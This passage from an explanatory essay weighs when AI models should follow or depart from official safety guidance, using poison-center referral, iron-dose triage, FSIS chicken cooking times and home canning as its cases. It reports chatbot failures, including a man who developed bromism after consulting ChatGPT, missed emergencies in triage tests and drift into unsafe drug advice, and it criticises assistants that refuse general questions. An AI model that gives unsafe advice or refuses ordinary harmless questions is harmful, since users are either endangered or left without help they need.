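Pham and Tran then built a system that keeps track of both the prior and the evidence. Before answering, the model writes notes, drawn from its training, about the facts in the context. It does this six times, because guesses tend to vary more between attempts than learned facts do. A small trained network gives each note a confidence score. The model then describes what the context contains, what it learned in training and how the two relate. A separate program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and chooses the most likely one only if its probability is above one half.

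The operator enters π, the share of contexts they expect to be right, and the selector adjusts the probability that each answer from the context is right. Pham and Tran trained the selector on data where one context in four was right. Suppose that, at this rate, it gives an answer from the context a 50% chance of being right. If the operator instead sets π to 95%, the odds rise 57-fold and the chance becomes 98%. With a source this reliable, a system that weighs the context as evidence will behave almost exactly like one that follows it.

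On GRACE, where most contexts are wrong or incomplete, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best rival. Most of the gain came from having the model state its knowledge separately. When the context was wrong but Qwen knew the answer, the plain reader was right 8.2% of the time, compared with 67% for the model with its notes.

GRACE contains no safety guidance, and its contexts are only database links with no publisher named, so it can't show how much weight to give an agency's name. Applying the results to agency advice is an inference. The logic of priors and evidence should still apply, but the percentages probably won't, particularly for the far stronger models behind current assistants.

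One of Pham and Tran's outside tests came closer to official guidance, using 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Qwen's own knowledge was wrong on these 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for the plain reader. Telling the system that 99% of contexts were right raised its score only to 8.8. When a model knows little about a subject, its own knowledge adds mostly noise, and a general-purpose model may know little about local law.

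### Better models

The case for weighing gets stronger as models' own judgement improves, but even a model that is right more often than the agency should seldom override it when wrongly overriding would do far more harm than wrongly deferring. Suppose the guidance is still right 90% of the time, the model is now right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the model is right in about 68% of cases. That is enough to favour the model if the two mistakes are equally bad, but it is far below the 99.9% chicken threshold. To reach that threshold on track record alone, the model could be wrong only about once in 9,000 questions.

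### Calibration, and who can check

The threshold is useful only if *p* is calibrated, so that answers assigned a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. Small errors in calibration matter a great deal when *p* is close to 100%. If *p* is 99.9% but the model is right only 99% of the time, departing from the chicken advice has an expected loss of 10, compared with 0.99 for following it.

Pham and Tran's selector was well calibrated on GRACE, the kind of material they had trained it on. Its stated confidence there was off by an average of about 3 percentage points with Qwen and 5 with Llama. It did much worse with Llama on ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89% of the documents contain deliberate alterations. Its confidence averaged 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. Assistants answer questions on subjects as different as cooking, medicine and wiring, and good calibration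 on one is little assurance of good calibration on the others.

An error of 3 points is tolerable when the threshold is 50% but far too large when it is 99.9%. Confirming that a model meets the higher threshold would also take a lot of work, because a tester would need about 3,000 test cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. In each case the model would have to confidently contradict an agency, and many of these cases would have no agreed answer to mark it against.

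A supporter of weighing can reply that *p* should already account for doubts about calibration. If there is a 1% chance that the model's confidence is baseless, and in that case it is right in only 31% of disagreements, then *p* can't go above about 0.993 however confident the model is, and the assistant should stick with the chart. This reply is fair, but it concedes most of the dispute, because a careful weigher will then nearly always follow official guidance where departing from it could do serious harm. Weighing would still change the answer where the mistakes are about equally bad, or where the model's advice is more cautious than the agency's, because the thresholds in those cases are low enough that imperfect calibration is sufficient.

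A cook can compare the assistant's answer with FSIS's chart, but can't inspect how a model turned several tables and a remark about a thermometer into a 97% chance. Being open about the disagreement helps. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty about the model's uncertainty is one of the values in OpenAI's October revision. Pham and Tran's system reports the context's answer and the model's own side by side. An assistant could likewise give the cook both the official figure and the holding time, and add that the chart is the safer guide if there is no record of the time. The cook would then know what the disagreement was about, but would still have to trust the assistant on how to resolve it.

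## The case for sending people to an official service: poisoning

Following official guidance and weighing it as evidence both assume that an official answer exists. One exists for chicken, but often not for a toddler who has gotten into the medicine cabinet, because the danger depends on facts about the child and the bottle that no published page contains. American poison centers conclude that an assistant should not try to settle such cases and should instead give the person the centers' phone number.

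Poison centers give free advice at any hour to anyone who has swallowed, inhaled or touched something that might be harmful. *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that the centers' national association paid for, counts 53 centers. They all share one phone number, 1-800-222-1222.

### What a specialist asks

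Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, accepts that a chatbot can explain what a substance is. But in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, he says that chatbots can't "safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. Drummond makes the same point in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, written for UVA Health, which runs a poison center in Virginia. She takes an iron supplement on her doctor's advice, but the same tablets would be "a whole different story" for her three-year-old.

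Suppose a parent finds a two-year-old next to an open bottle of ferrous sulfate, a common iron tablet for adults, and calls a poison center. The specialist might ask questions to check the case against thresholds from a guideline that the American poison centers' association published in 2005 for handling iron cases by phone.

1. Is the child in trouble now? If the child is struggling to breathe, hard to wake or having a seizure, the parent should hang up and call 911.
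2. What exactly is in the bottle? The label says 325 mg of ferrous sulfate per tablet. Only about 65 mg of that is iron, which is the part that does the damage. Children's chewable vitamins with iron are much less dangerous, and the specialist could usually leave a child who had eaten those at home.
3. How many tablets could the child have eaten? The bottle held 30, the parent has taken three and 20 are left. Nobody saw what happened, so the specialist assumes that the child ate all seven.
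4. How much does the child weigh? At 14 kg, the dose is 7 × 65 ÷ 14, or 32.5 mg of iron per kilogram.
5. When did it happen, and has the child been sick? Severe or persistent vomiting means a trip to hospital whatever the sum comes to. A child who is still well six hours later is unlikely to fall ill.
6. Was anything else within reach, and does the child have any medical conditions?

The guideline recommends hospital for a child who has swallowed 40 mg or more of iron per kilogram of body weight. The two-year-old has had 32.5 mg per kilogram, so the specialist can tell the parent to keep the child at home, explain what to watch for, and call back later. A one-year-old who weighs 10 kg and ate the same seven tablets would have had 45.5 mg per kilogram and would need to go to hospital. So would the two-year-old if nine tablets were missing instead of seven. An assistant that mistook the 325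 mg on the label for the amount of iron would calculate the two-year-old's dose as 162.5 mg per kilogram and badly frighten a family whose child could have stayed at home.

A current language model can easily do this sum. The poison centers' argument shows that the questions have to be asked before the rule is applied, but not that a person has to ask them. Bruce Ruck, managing director of the New Jersey Poison Control Center, comes closer to arguing for a person when he tells Rutgers Health that the most important information is sometimes "what emerges during a conversation". A frightened parent doesn't know which details matter, and may not mention the grandmother's heart pills on the same shelf. Even so, poison advice services already have software do part of the job.

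### Rule-based tools

Americans can use two online tools instead of phoning. The centers' association runs one at PoisonHelp.org, and the other is webPOISONCONTROL. Neither is a chatbot. The association's page *AI Medical Diagnosis* explains that its tool applies an algorithm to what the user enters, and that experts write, review and update the recommendations.

| | Telephone center | Rule-based online tool | General chatbot |
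|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Whatever the specialist thinks relevant | webPOISONCONTROL: substance, amount, age, weight, specific symptoms. PoisonHelp: substance, age, whether there are symptoms | Varies from chat to chat |
| Where the advice comes from | A trained specialist | Rules that experts wrote in advance | The model's own knowledge, sometimes with a web search |
| Possible advice | Stay home or go to hospital | webPOISONCONTROL: stay home, go to hospital or phone a center. PoisonHelp: stay home or phone a center | Anything |
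| Follow-up | The specialist can call back | webPOISONCONTROL: automatic. PoisonHelp: none | Usually none unless the user returns |

*How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree*, a poster by Chary, Reid and Litovitz at a toxicology conference in Boston in March 2026, compared both tools with a call center. The study started with 1,274 cases from one site and removed 474 that were not straightforward, including those involving self-harm, pregnancy, more than one substance, babies under six months or people already on their way to hospital. Toxicologists then entered the remaining cases into each tool. Nearly half of the 800 cases involved children under six, and most involved something swallowed.

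| Advice | Call center | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 740 (93%) | 499 (62%) | 138 (17%) |
| Go to an emergency department | 60 (7%) | 14 (2%) | 0 |
| Phone a poison center | 0 | 287 (36%) | 662 (83%) |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Compared with the call center, webPOISONCONTROL scored 0.22 and PoisonHelp 0.03. These scores make the tools look worse than they are, because a call center can't advise its callers to phone a call center, so every time a tool gave that advice it counted as a disagreement. When the tools gave a final answer, webPOISONCONTROL matched the center in 501 of 513 cases (98%) and PoisonHelp in 137 of 138.

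The dangerous mistake is to keep someone at home who needs a hospital. webPOISONCONTROL advised three people to stay home whom the center sent to hospital, and PoisonHelp advised one. Chary and colleagues judged that the center had been overcautious in two of the three webPOISONCONTROL cases and that the third person needed only a non-urgent psychiatric assessment. The PoisonHelp case was a toddler who had swallowed an object, and the hospital sent the child home after an x-ray. webPOISONCONTROL also sent nine people to hospital whom the center did not. Two of them were adults who had taken opioids and had no naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, so sending them to hospital seems reasonable.

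The poster's contact address belongs to the organization that runs webPOISONCONTROL, so the poster's assessment of those three cases deserves some scepticism. Toxicologists also type in better information than worried parents do. The organization's page *Our research* summarizes an earlier study of 9,256 cases, in which webPOISONCONTROL told 73.3% of people to stay home, 24.5% to phone a center and 2.1% to go to an emergency department.

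The two tools probably differ so much because PoisonHelp doesn't ask for the amount or the child's weight. Without them it can't do the iron calculation, and it has to refer any case where the dose matters to the call center. Of the 740 people whom the call center would have kept at home, PoisonHelp told 603 to phone, compared with 235 for webPOISONCONTROL. Asking those two questions would prevent many of these calls, and a general chatbot can ask them too.

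Toxicologists are experimenting with AI themselves. The American College of Medical Toxicology's *2026 Conference Program* lists a talk by Chary on AMIGO, an AI model that predicts which people calling from home will need a hospital.

### Chatbots on poisoning cases

The early tests of chatbots on poisoning used GPT-4o and are now out of date. In *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios*, a toxicologist gave it ten invented emergency-department cases. *Performance of GPT‐4o in the management of toxicological exposures* (Ozer, Bulbul and colleagues, 2025) compared it with doctors training in emergency medicine. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five first-aid scenarios, including an opioid overdose. Both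 models got full marks for judging how urgently the person needed care, but GPT-4o averaged only 1.5 out of 2 for the first aid.

In a newer and more demanding test, *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026) gave seven chatbots 25 rare or difficult poisoning cases. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, each diagnosed 96% correctly, and the other four diagnosed 88% to 92% correctly. Treatment advice was less reliable. Gemini and DeepSeek were more likely to make unsupported recommendations, and an older GPT model sometimes gave exact drug or antidote doses that a doctor would have to check.

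These scores are impressive, but the chatbots were solving a different problem from the parent's. They had to identify the poison from a tidy description, whereas the parent usually knows what the poison is but hasn't said how much is missing or what the child weighs. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, a review, warns that people's own accounts may leave out the timing, the dose and even the substance. A more useful test would have parents type the poster's 800 cases into a current chatbot, and would then compare its advice with the call center's.

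### Whether a chatbot knows when to refer

The best evidence on this comes from triage in general, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

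It told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). It also sent the patient to a doctor in 83 of 128 responses to cases that didn't need one (65%), though never to an emergency department. Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 involved a severe asthma attack and the other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed none in 128 responses.

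Two other results are more relevant to poisoning. When a friend or relative in the test case played the symptoms down, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% otherwise. Parents often hear "she's probably fine" from someone else in the room. A safe referral rule also can't depend on irrelevant lab results, but in one case the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health shows to people at risk of suicide did. The patient had thought about taking pills, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none when the researchers added normal blood tests to the same case.

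The 52% figure has not proved a good measure of chatbots generally. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold in early 2026, using the basic version of each case. The models missed 17% of the emergencies with the original prompt, which demanded a single letter and forbade questions. They missed 50% when patients described the same cases in everyday language and the models could answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer those same messages with a letter.

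In every free-text "miss", the model told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. Many of these answers added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high, but the scoring ignored conditions. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. The models were starting a conversation, as a poison specialist would, but the test scored their first message as a final answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they note that their results can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

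More recent models still misjudge how urgently some people need care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three on questions about breathing problems. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 advised care that was not urgent enough in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Across all questions, 5% to 7% of their responses were too cautious. An error rate of 8% on high-risk questions is a good reason for an assistant to refer people to a poison center when one will answer within minutes.

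### Sodium bromide and an antidepressant

Two cases show the uses and limits of a referral rule. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him on a psychiatric hold. Poison control helped them work out from odd chloride readings in his blood that he had bromide poisoning, which was once a common reason for psychiatric admission but is now rare. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

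The man had read that table salt was bad for him and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

Retellings tend to make claims that the case report doesn't. Drummond, for example, writes that the man "was told" the swap was a good choice. His doctors never saw the chat, but they think he read that bromide can replace chloride, probably in a context such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. OpenAI told Fox News Digital that ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional advice and that the company has trained its systems to encourage people to seek it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's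 *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*.

A rule to refer poisonings to an official service would probably not have helped him, because he hadn't swallowed anything yet and his question may have looked like chemistry homework. He needed an assistant to tell him that bromide is toxic to eat, or to ask what the substitute was for. Both responses depend on the model's own knowledge, so developers can't replace that knowledge with a phone number for the model to give out.

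In the New Jersey case, which went better, a 32-year-old pregnant woman took her husband's antidepressant by mistake and asked an AI platform what to do. According to Rutgers Health, it directed her to the Poison Help line, and within minutes she was talking to a specialist, who considered the drug and the stage of her pregnancy before advising her. Chary and colleagues had excluded pregnant women from their set of simple cases, so even they would not leave a question like hers to a web form.

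Diane Calello, the center's medical director, credits the platform with recognizing its limits. She may be right, but an assistant that gives out the number whenever anyone mentions a pill would have sent the same reply. One good referral can't show whether the assistant used judgement, which matters a good deal to everyone else who asks about a pill.

### Where referral fails

Some people have no poison center to call. The GPT-4o study with ten invented cases was a response to the worldwide shortage of poison centers and toxicologists. Where there is no center, an assistant that only says "call poison control" leaves the family worse off than one that asks the specialist's questions itself and sends doubtful cases to the nearest hospital. Smollin compares a chatbot with a specialist, but in much of the world the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or a neighbour.

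Other people have a poison center but won't use it. Some prefer the internet to the telephone, which was one reason for building webPOISONCONTROL. Others have taken something illegal and think a chatbot is more private. Drummond says her center keeps calls confidential, while many chatbots store conversations. An assistant should pass that on. If the person still refuses, the assistant should tell them which symptoms mean they need an ambulance and urge them not to stay alone. It should not help them plan the next dose. The California centers cite a teenager who relied on ChatGPT for drug advice and died of an overdose. Smollin warns that chatbots that start with good advice can drift into unsafe answers as people rephrase the question.

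An assistant can also refer people too often, and the harm depends heavily on where it sends them. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* reports a review of 348 children under six whose families had taken them to New Jersey emergency departments without first calling a poison center. Using only what a parent could have said over the phone, two toxicologists concluded that 38% of the children definitely didn't need to go and another 27% probably didn't. An assistant that tells every parent whose child swallows a berry to go to the emergency room would add to these unnecessary visits, while one that tells them to call poison control would prevent many of them.

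Calls have a downside too, though a much smaller one. If *q* is the chance that someone needs a hospital, *h* the harm of missing it and *k* the trouble of a phone call, calling is worthwhile when *qh* > *k*. The center on the poster sent 60 of its 800 callers to hospital, so *q* was about 0.075, and a call was worth making if a missed case is more than about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary call, which it obviously is. For a child who has licked some toothpaste, *q* may be one in a million, and the assistant can just say that the child is very unlikely to need a hospital.

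The centers themselves want people to call in a wider range of situations. The California system lists swallowed toothpaste among its reasons to call, and asks to be the first call for any question that starts "I accidentally took", "My child ate" or "Is this toxic?" People use the first two phrases when something has already happened, but someone asking "Is this toxic?" may be choosing a houseplant. An assistant that refuses to tell that person about lilies protects nobody, and it teaches people to skip over the phone number, which they may need later.

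Callers already seem to make this division. Metz and colleagues found that contacts with poison centers have fallen since the early 2010s because far fewer people ask for general information, possibly because they look it up online. Cases in which someone has been exposed to a poison have declined only slightly, and more of them are serious. The centers' core funding, adjusted for inflation, fell from $190 million in 2011 to $175 million in 2024. If chatbots sent many people to the centers with questions about toothpaste, they would add to the workload of a service that has less money and harder cases. The study estimates that each dollar spent on the centers brings $16.77 in benefits, which supports funding them properly but doesn't mean that every extra call is worth having.

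A sensible policy is therefore to answer general questions and refer people to a poison service after an actual exposure, unless it is plainly trivial. OpenAI's rule against giving definitive medical advice is roughly consistent with this. The bromide case shows the main difficulty, which is that a question can sound general when the person plans to eat the substance. The assistant can ask "what is this for?" in one line.

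### What to say before the call

An assistant that refers a user to a poison center should still give any advice that can't wait until someone answers the phone. If the poisoned person has collapsed, is having a seizure, can't be woken or is struggling to breathe, the reply should start with the emergency number and not mention the poison center.

Otherwise, the assistant's reply should begin with first aid. CalOptima's *Responding to a Child's Poisoning* tells parents to take the substance away and get the child to spit out any that is left. A child who has breathed in fumes should be moved to fresh air. If the poison is on the skin or in the eyes, the parent should remove any contaminated clothing and rinse the area with running water for 15 to 20 minutes. Vanderbilt Health's *Poisoning in Children* adds that parents should keep the container and should not make the child vomit, with syrup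 of ipecac or anything else. It also warns them not to follow the poisoning instructions on the packaging, which are often out of date. An assistant that searches for the product and copies the first aid from its label could therefore do harm, even though it cites a source.

This advice is the same for nearly every child, so the assistant can follow official guidance by default and refer parents to the poison center only for the part that varies. It can also shorten the call by telling the parent to have the bottle in hand, count what is missing, and note the child's weight and the time. Valley Children's asks parents to tell the center what treatment they have already given. That includes any treatment the chatbot suggested.

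The phone number has to be right for the country. The American number is so common on English-language websites that a model may well give it to a parent in Leeds, who should call NHS 111, or in Melbourne, where the poisons line is 13 11 26. If the assistant doesn't know where the person is, it should give first aid instructions straight away and ask for the country in the same message.

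## Whether the official figure is safer than general knowledge: cooking and preserving food

The American chart gives every cook the same temperature for chicken, 165°F, whereas a poison specialist works out a new answer for each caller. The science behind the chart is public, so anyone can calculate how much safer 165°F is than an assistant's "four minutes at 150°F". Home canning relies on the same science, but an assistant can do almost nothing to improve on the official canning instructions.

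### How an agency sets a cooking temperature

An agency first chooses a target organism. For meat and poultry, FSIS uses *Salmonella*, because heat that destroys it also destroys most other dangerous bacteria, including *Campylobacter* and *Listeria*.

The agency then decides how many of the bacteria must die. Microbiologists count in powers of ten, or "logs", so a one-log reduction kills 90% of the bacteria and a two-log reduction kills 99%. American plants normally have to achieve a seven-log reduction in cooked poultry, which is a ten-million-fold cut. Roast beef needs only 6.5 logs, because national surveys found less *Salmonella* on raw beef than on raw poultry. The seven-log standard already includes some caution, since FSIS chose it to cope with the most contaminated birds.

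The last step is to find out how long the killing takes at each temperature. *D* is the time needed to kill 90% of the bacteria at a constant temperature, so holding the meat there for a time *t* gives

log reduction = *t*/*D*.

*D* shrinks quickly as the meat gets hotter. The number of degrees that changes it tenfold is called *z*. If *D*₀ is the value at some temperature *T*₀, then the value at another temperature *T* is

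*D* = *D*₀ × 10^((*T*₀ − *T*)/*z*).

FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* gives the cooking times for chicken. At 145°F, very lean chicken needs 8.4 minutes (504 seconds) for a seven-log reduction, so *D* is 504 ÷ 7, or 72 seconds. At 155°F it needs 44.2 seconds, so *D* is 6.3 seconds. The ten-degree increase divides *D* by 11.4, so *z* is about 9.5°F. Another ten degrees, to 165°F, divides *D* by 11.4 again, so a seven-log reduction takes about four seconds. FSIS lists this as under ten seconds and counts it as instant.

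| Temperature in the middle | Seven-log time, 1% fat | Seven-log time, 12% fat | *D*, 1% fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145°F | 8.4 min | 13 min | 72 s |
| 150°F | 2.7 min | 4.2 min | 23 s |
| 155°F | 44 s | 54 s | 6.3 s |
| 160°F | 14 s | 17 s | 2 s |
| 165°F | under 10 s | under 10 s | about 0.6 s |

The formula is an approximation, because bacteria don't die at a perfectly steady rate. Chicken with 7% fat needs 29 minutes at 140°F. After 12 minutes, the formula gives a 2.9-log reduction, while the more detailed model behind the tables gives 2.7.

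FSIS worked out that 12-minute case because some plants were cooking poultry by the agency's beef table, which allows 12 minutes at 140°F. The agency had no record of anyone falling ill as a result, but the poultry was getting about four logs less bacterial reduction than it should. An assistant working from memory could also apply a beef time to poultry. At 150°F, a seven-log reduction takes 72 seconds for beef and 2.7 minutes for lean chicken.

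### How much margin 165°F leaves

According to FSIS's *Information on Validation of Labeled Cooking Instructions*, 165°F gives at least a seven-log reduction. This household figure is higher than the agency requires of plants, which may still use an older rule that poultry only has to reach 160°F. FSIS reasons that the meat may well stay that hot for the necessary 14 to 27 seconds while someone takes its temperature. Home cooks who use 165°F don't need to time how long the meat stays hot.

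This margin matters most when the thermometer reads too high. The table below gives the log reduction in lean chicken in that case, assuming that meat cooked to 165°F stays at its peak temperature for 30 seconds. It leaves out bacteria that die while the meat heats up or cools down.

| Thermometer reads too high by | 150°F for 4 minutes | 150°F for an hour | 165°F for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
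| 0°F | 10 | over 20 | over 20 |
| 5°F | 3.3 | over 20 | 15 |
| 10°F | 1.1 | 17 | 4.8 |

With an accurate thermometer, all three methods pass easily. If the thermometer reads ten degrees too high, the four-minute method leaves about one *Salmonella* in 13 alive, while cooking to the official figure leaves one in 56,000. An hour at 150°F does better than either. "Lower for longer" is correct, and with a long enough hold it can be safer than following the chart. The advice is risky when it gives the shortest time that works and relies on the cook's thermometer being right.

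Processing plants have to allow for thermometer error. If a plant needs to reach 165°F and its thermometer is accurate to within one degree, FSIS tells it to aim for at least 166°F. Few home cooks know how far off their thermometers are.

Thick cuts cause a different problem because safety depends on the coldest spot, which is easy to miss. After five recalls of undercooked poultry in 2016 and 2017, investigators found that some plants had measured in the wrong place or averaged several readings. Meat that is twice as thick also takes roughly four times as long to heat through. If it warms slowly, *Staphylococcus aureus* can multiply and leave behind a toxin that cooking doesn't destroy. FSIS therefore recommends that meat spend no more than six hours between 50°F and 130°F while heating. The log-reduction formula covers only live bacteria, so it doesn't account for the toxin.

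In a dry oven, the surface of the meat can also heat too slowly because evaporation cools it, much as sweat cools skin. A probe in the middle may not detect this. FSIS does not consider it a concern with a grill or a hot pan, where direct heat cooks the surface before it can dry out. An assistant would therefore need to know how the cook is heating the chicken before offering a time from the table.

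It would also need to know who is eating. Suppose a raw breast carries 10,000 *Salmonella*. A seven-log reduction leaves about a one in 1,000 chance that any survive, whereas a 3.3-log reduction leaves about five alive. Five bacteria might not harm a healthy adult, but babies, pregnant women, frail older people and anyone with a weak immune system are at greater risk.

The lower temperatures have a good record in processing plants. FSIS knows of no plant that had a *Salmonella* problem after following its time, temperature and humidity rules and monitoring them properly. This record is reassuring about the science behind the lower temperatures, but less reassuring about their use in home kitchens.

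### Why the British and American figures differ

The British advice requires more time than FSIS's tables do at nearly every temperature, although it looks more lenient because it goes down to 60°C (140°F). The table compares the Food Standards Agency's times for households with FSIS's seven-log times for chicken, from the leanest to the fattiest.

| Temperature in the middle | British household advice | FSIS's tables for plants |
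|---|---|---|
| 60°C (140°F) | 45 min | 25 to 35 min |
| 65°C (149°F) | 10 min | 3.5 to 5.4 min |
| 70°C (158°F) | 2 min | 22 to 27 s |
| 75°C (167°F) | 30 s | instant |
| 80°C (176°F) | 6 s | instant |

According to the Food Standards Agency's *Less than thoroughly cooked beef burgers guidance for food businesses*, 70°C for two minutes achieves a six-log reduction in harmful bacteria. By FSIS's figures, the same treatment would reduce *Salmonella* in chicken by more than 30 logs, so the British figure is probably meant for a more heat-resistant bacterium. This is likely *Listeria monocytogenes*, since food manufacturers widely use 70°C for two minutes as the standard for reducing it by six logs.

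The spacing of the British times supports the same conclusion. They fall from 45 minutes to two as the temperature rises from 60°C to 70°C, which gives a *z* of about 7.4°C, compared with about 5.3°C for FSIS's chicken times. Different bacteria have different values of *z*, so the two agencies probably based their times on different bacteria. FSIS doesn't ask plants for separate proof that they kill *Listeria*, because it accepts a sufficient kill of *Salmonella* as proof.

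The agencies also give cooks different kinds of instructions. The American figure has no timing, which makes it easy to remember. The British list covers food in general and allows lower temperatures if the food is held at them for longer, which is why the breast at 150°F could pass in England but not in the United States. Conversely, chicken that reaches 165°F (74°C) for only a moment passes in the United States, but under the British guidance it needs roughly 40 seconds at that temperature, though a hot breast will usually stay hot enough for that long on the plate.

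Neither agency has made a scientific mistake, and an assistant can explain both figures to a curious cook, but it should give each temperature with its own rule on timing. Mixing the two is dangerous. For example, an assistant might give the British 60°C without a holding time because the American figure has none.

### Home canning

In home canning, people heat food in jars until the jars seal, then keep them on a shelf for months. The main danger is *Clostridium botulinum*, a soil bacterium that forms dormant spores. Boiling kills most bacteria but not these spores, which can then grow in a sealed jar of green beans because it is moist, low in acid and free of oxygen. The growing bacteria produce a toxin that can paralyse the breathing muscles, and the food may look and smell normal.

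The formulas used for chicken also show why low-acid food needs a pressure canner. At 250°F, *D* for the spores is about 0.2 minutes and *z* is about 18°F. Commercial canners traditionally aim for a 12-log reduction, which takes about two and a half minutes at that temperature. The same reduction takes about nine minutes at 240°F, which a home pressure canner can reach. At 212°F, the boiling point of water at sea level, it would take more than five hours.

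Those times apply to the coldest point in the jar, and several ordinary details affect them.

- **Acidity.** The spores can't grow in food with a pH of 4.6 or lower, so jam and most fruit need only enough heat to kill weaker microbes. The National Center for Home Food Preservation, which publishes tested recipes from the University of Georgia, accepts unpressurised steam for high-acid foods on that basis. Tomatoes are close to the limit, so tested recipes add lemon juice or another acid.
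- **Jar size and texture.** Heat takes longer to reach the middle of a bigger jar. It also moves more slowly through a thick purée than through broth, which can circulate.
- **Altitude.** Water boils at about 203°F at 5,000 feet, so boiling does less. The gauge on a pressure canner measures pressure above that of the surrounding air, which is thinner there. The same reading therefore means steam about 6°F cooler, and killing the spores takes about twice as long.

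Suppose someone asks an assistant to improve a tested tomato salsa recipe. The assistant adds more onions and peppers, cuts the vinegar because the cook dislikes sour food, and switches from pint jars to quarts. The extra vegetables and reduced vinegar may raise the pH above 4.6, and the larger jars heat more slowly. A cook could easily miss these problems because the changes seem sensible, the recipe still looks like salsa, and the lids will still seal.

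In *TikTok influencers are promoting a home remedy to boost the immune system* (September 2026), Kovac reported on people fermenting garlic in honey, a remedy that could cause botulism. Both ingredients are in most kitchens, and the mixture doesn't look dangerous.

An assistant can't fix such recipes by calculating a new processing time. The calculation requires the temperature at the coldest point in the jar, which nobody can get from a list of ingredients. Researchers and commercial canners measure it with probes inside the jars. Penn State Extension's *Use Validated Recipes to Preserve Foods* stresses that even commercial canners have no general formula for adjusting a process without those measurements. Extension services, the branches of American universities that teach the public practical subjects, tell home canners to use only recipes tested this way.

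Many people don't use tested recipes when they can food at home. Students in Penn State's canning classes often say that they use recipes from relatives or websites, or make up their own, according to Penn State Extension's *The Science of Home Food Preservation*. Penn State Extension's *Update Canning Recipes* recommends tested recipes from 1994 or later, because older books often give shorter processing times and don't add acid to tomatoes. Some also tell readers to pour hot jam into a jar and wait for the lid to pop, without heating the jar afterwards. A canning time that an AI model produces from memory could come from one of these outdated recipes.

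Official recipes don't cover everything people want to preserve. *Survey Results Toward Validating a Novel Low-Acid Seafood Recipe for Home Canning* (2025) reports that about a third of 502 respondents wanted a new fish recipe. Only 75.5% knew to use a pressure canner for fish. The researchers chose a seafood broth to test first. Until a tested recipe exists, an assistant should tell the cook that there isn't one and suggest freezing instead of offering its own canning recipe, which might not prevent botulism.

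### What tests of assistants have measured

General knowledge about food safety, as it circulates online and in print, often seems unreliable. *Food Safety Information in Produce Washing and Cooking Doneness Videos on TikTok* (2026) checked 100 videos against government guidance and found mismatches in 76. Food professionals followed the guidance in 41.9% of their videos and other creators in 15.9%. The videos that users saved most often were more likely to depart from it. An older study, *Evaluating food safety risk messages in popular cookbooks*, found that only 123 of the 1,497 recipes where a thermometer could be used gave a final temperature.

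Those figures measure agreement with agencies, but advice can differ from an agency's without being dangerous. For example, a video that correctly explained how to hold chicken at 150°F might count as a mismatch. Assistants also don't simply repeat the average video, so these results can't replace a test of the assistants themselves.

Few studies have tested this directly. Demirsoy and Dikici (2026), in *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, put 15 popular questions about food poisoning to GPT-4o, older versions of DeepSeek and Mistral, and Google's search summaries. Two experts rated the answers with DISCERN, a 16-question scale for health information with a maximum score of 80. DeepSeek scored 74 and 75, ChatGPT 61 and 62, and Google 30 and 34. The chatbots' answers required roughly a tenth- or eleventh-grade reading level, while American health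 bodies recommend sixth grade.

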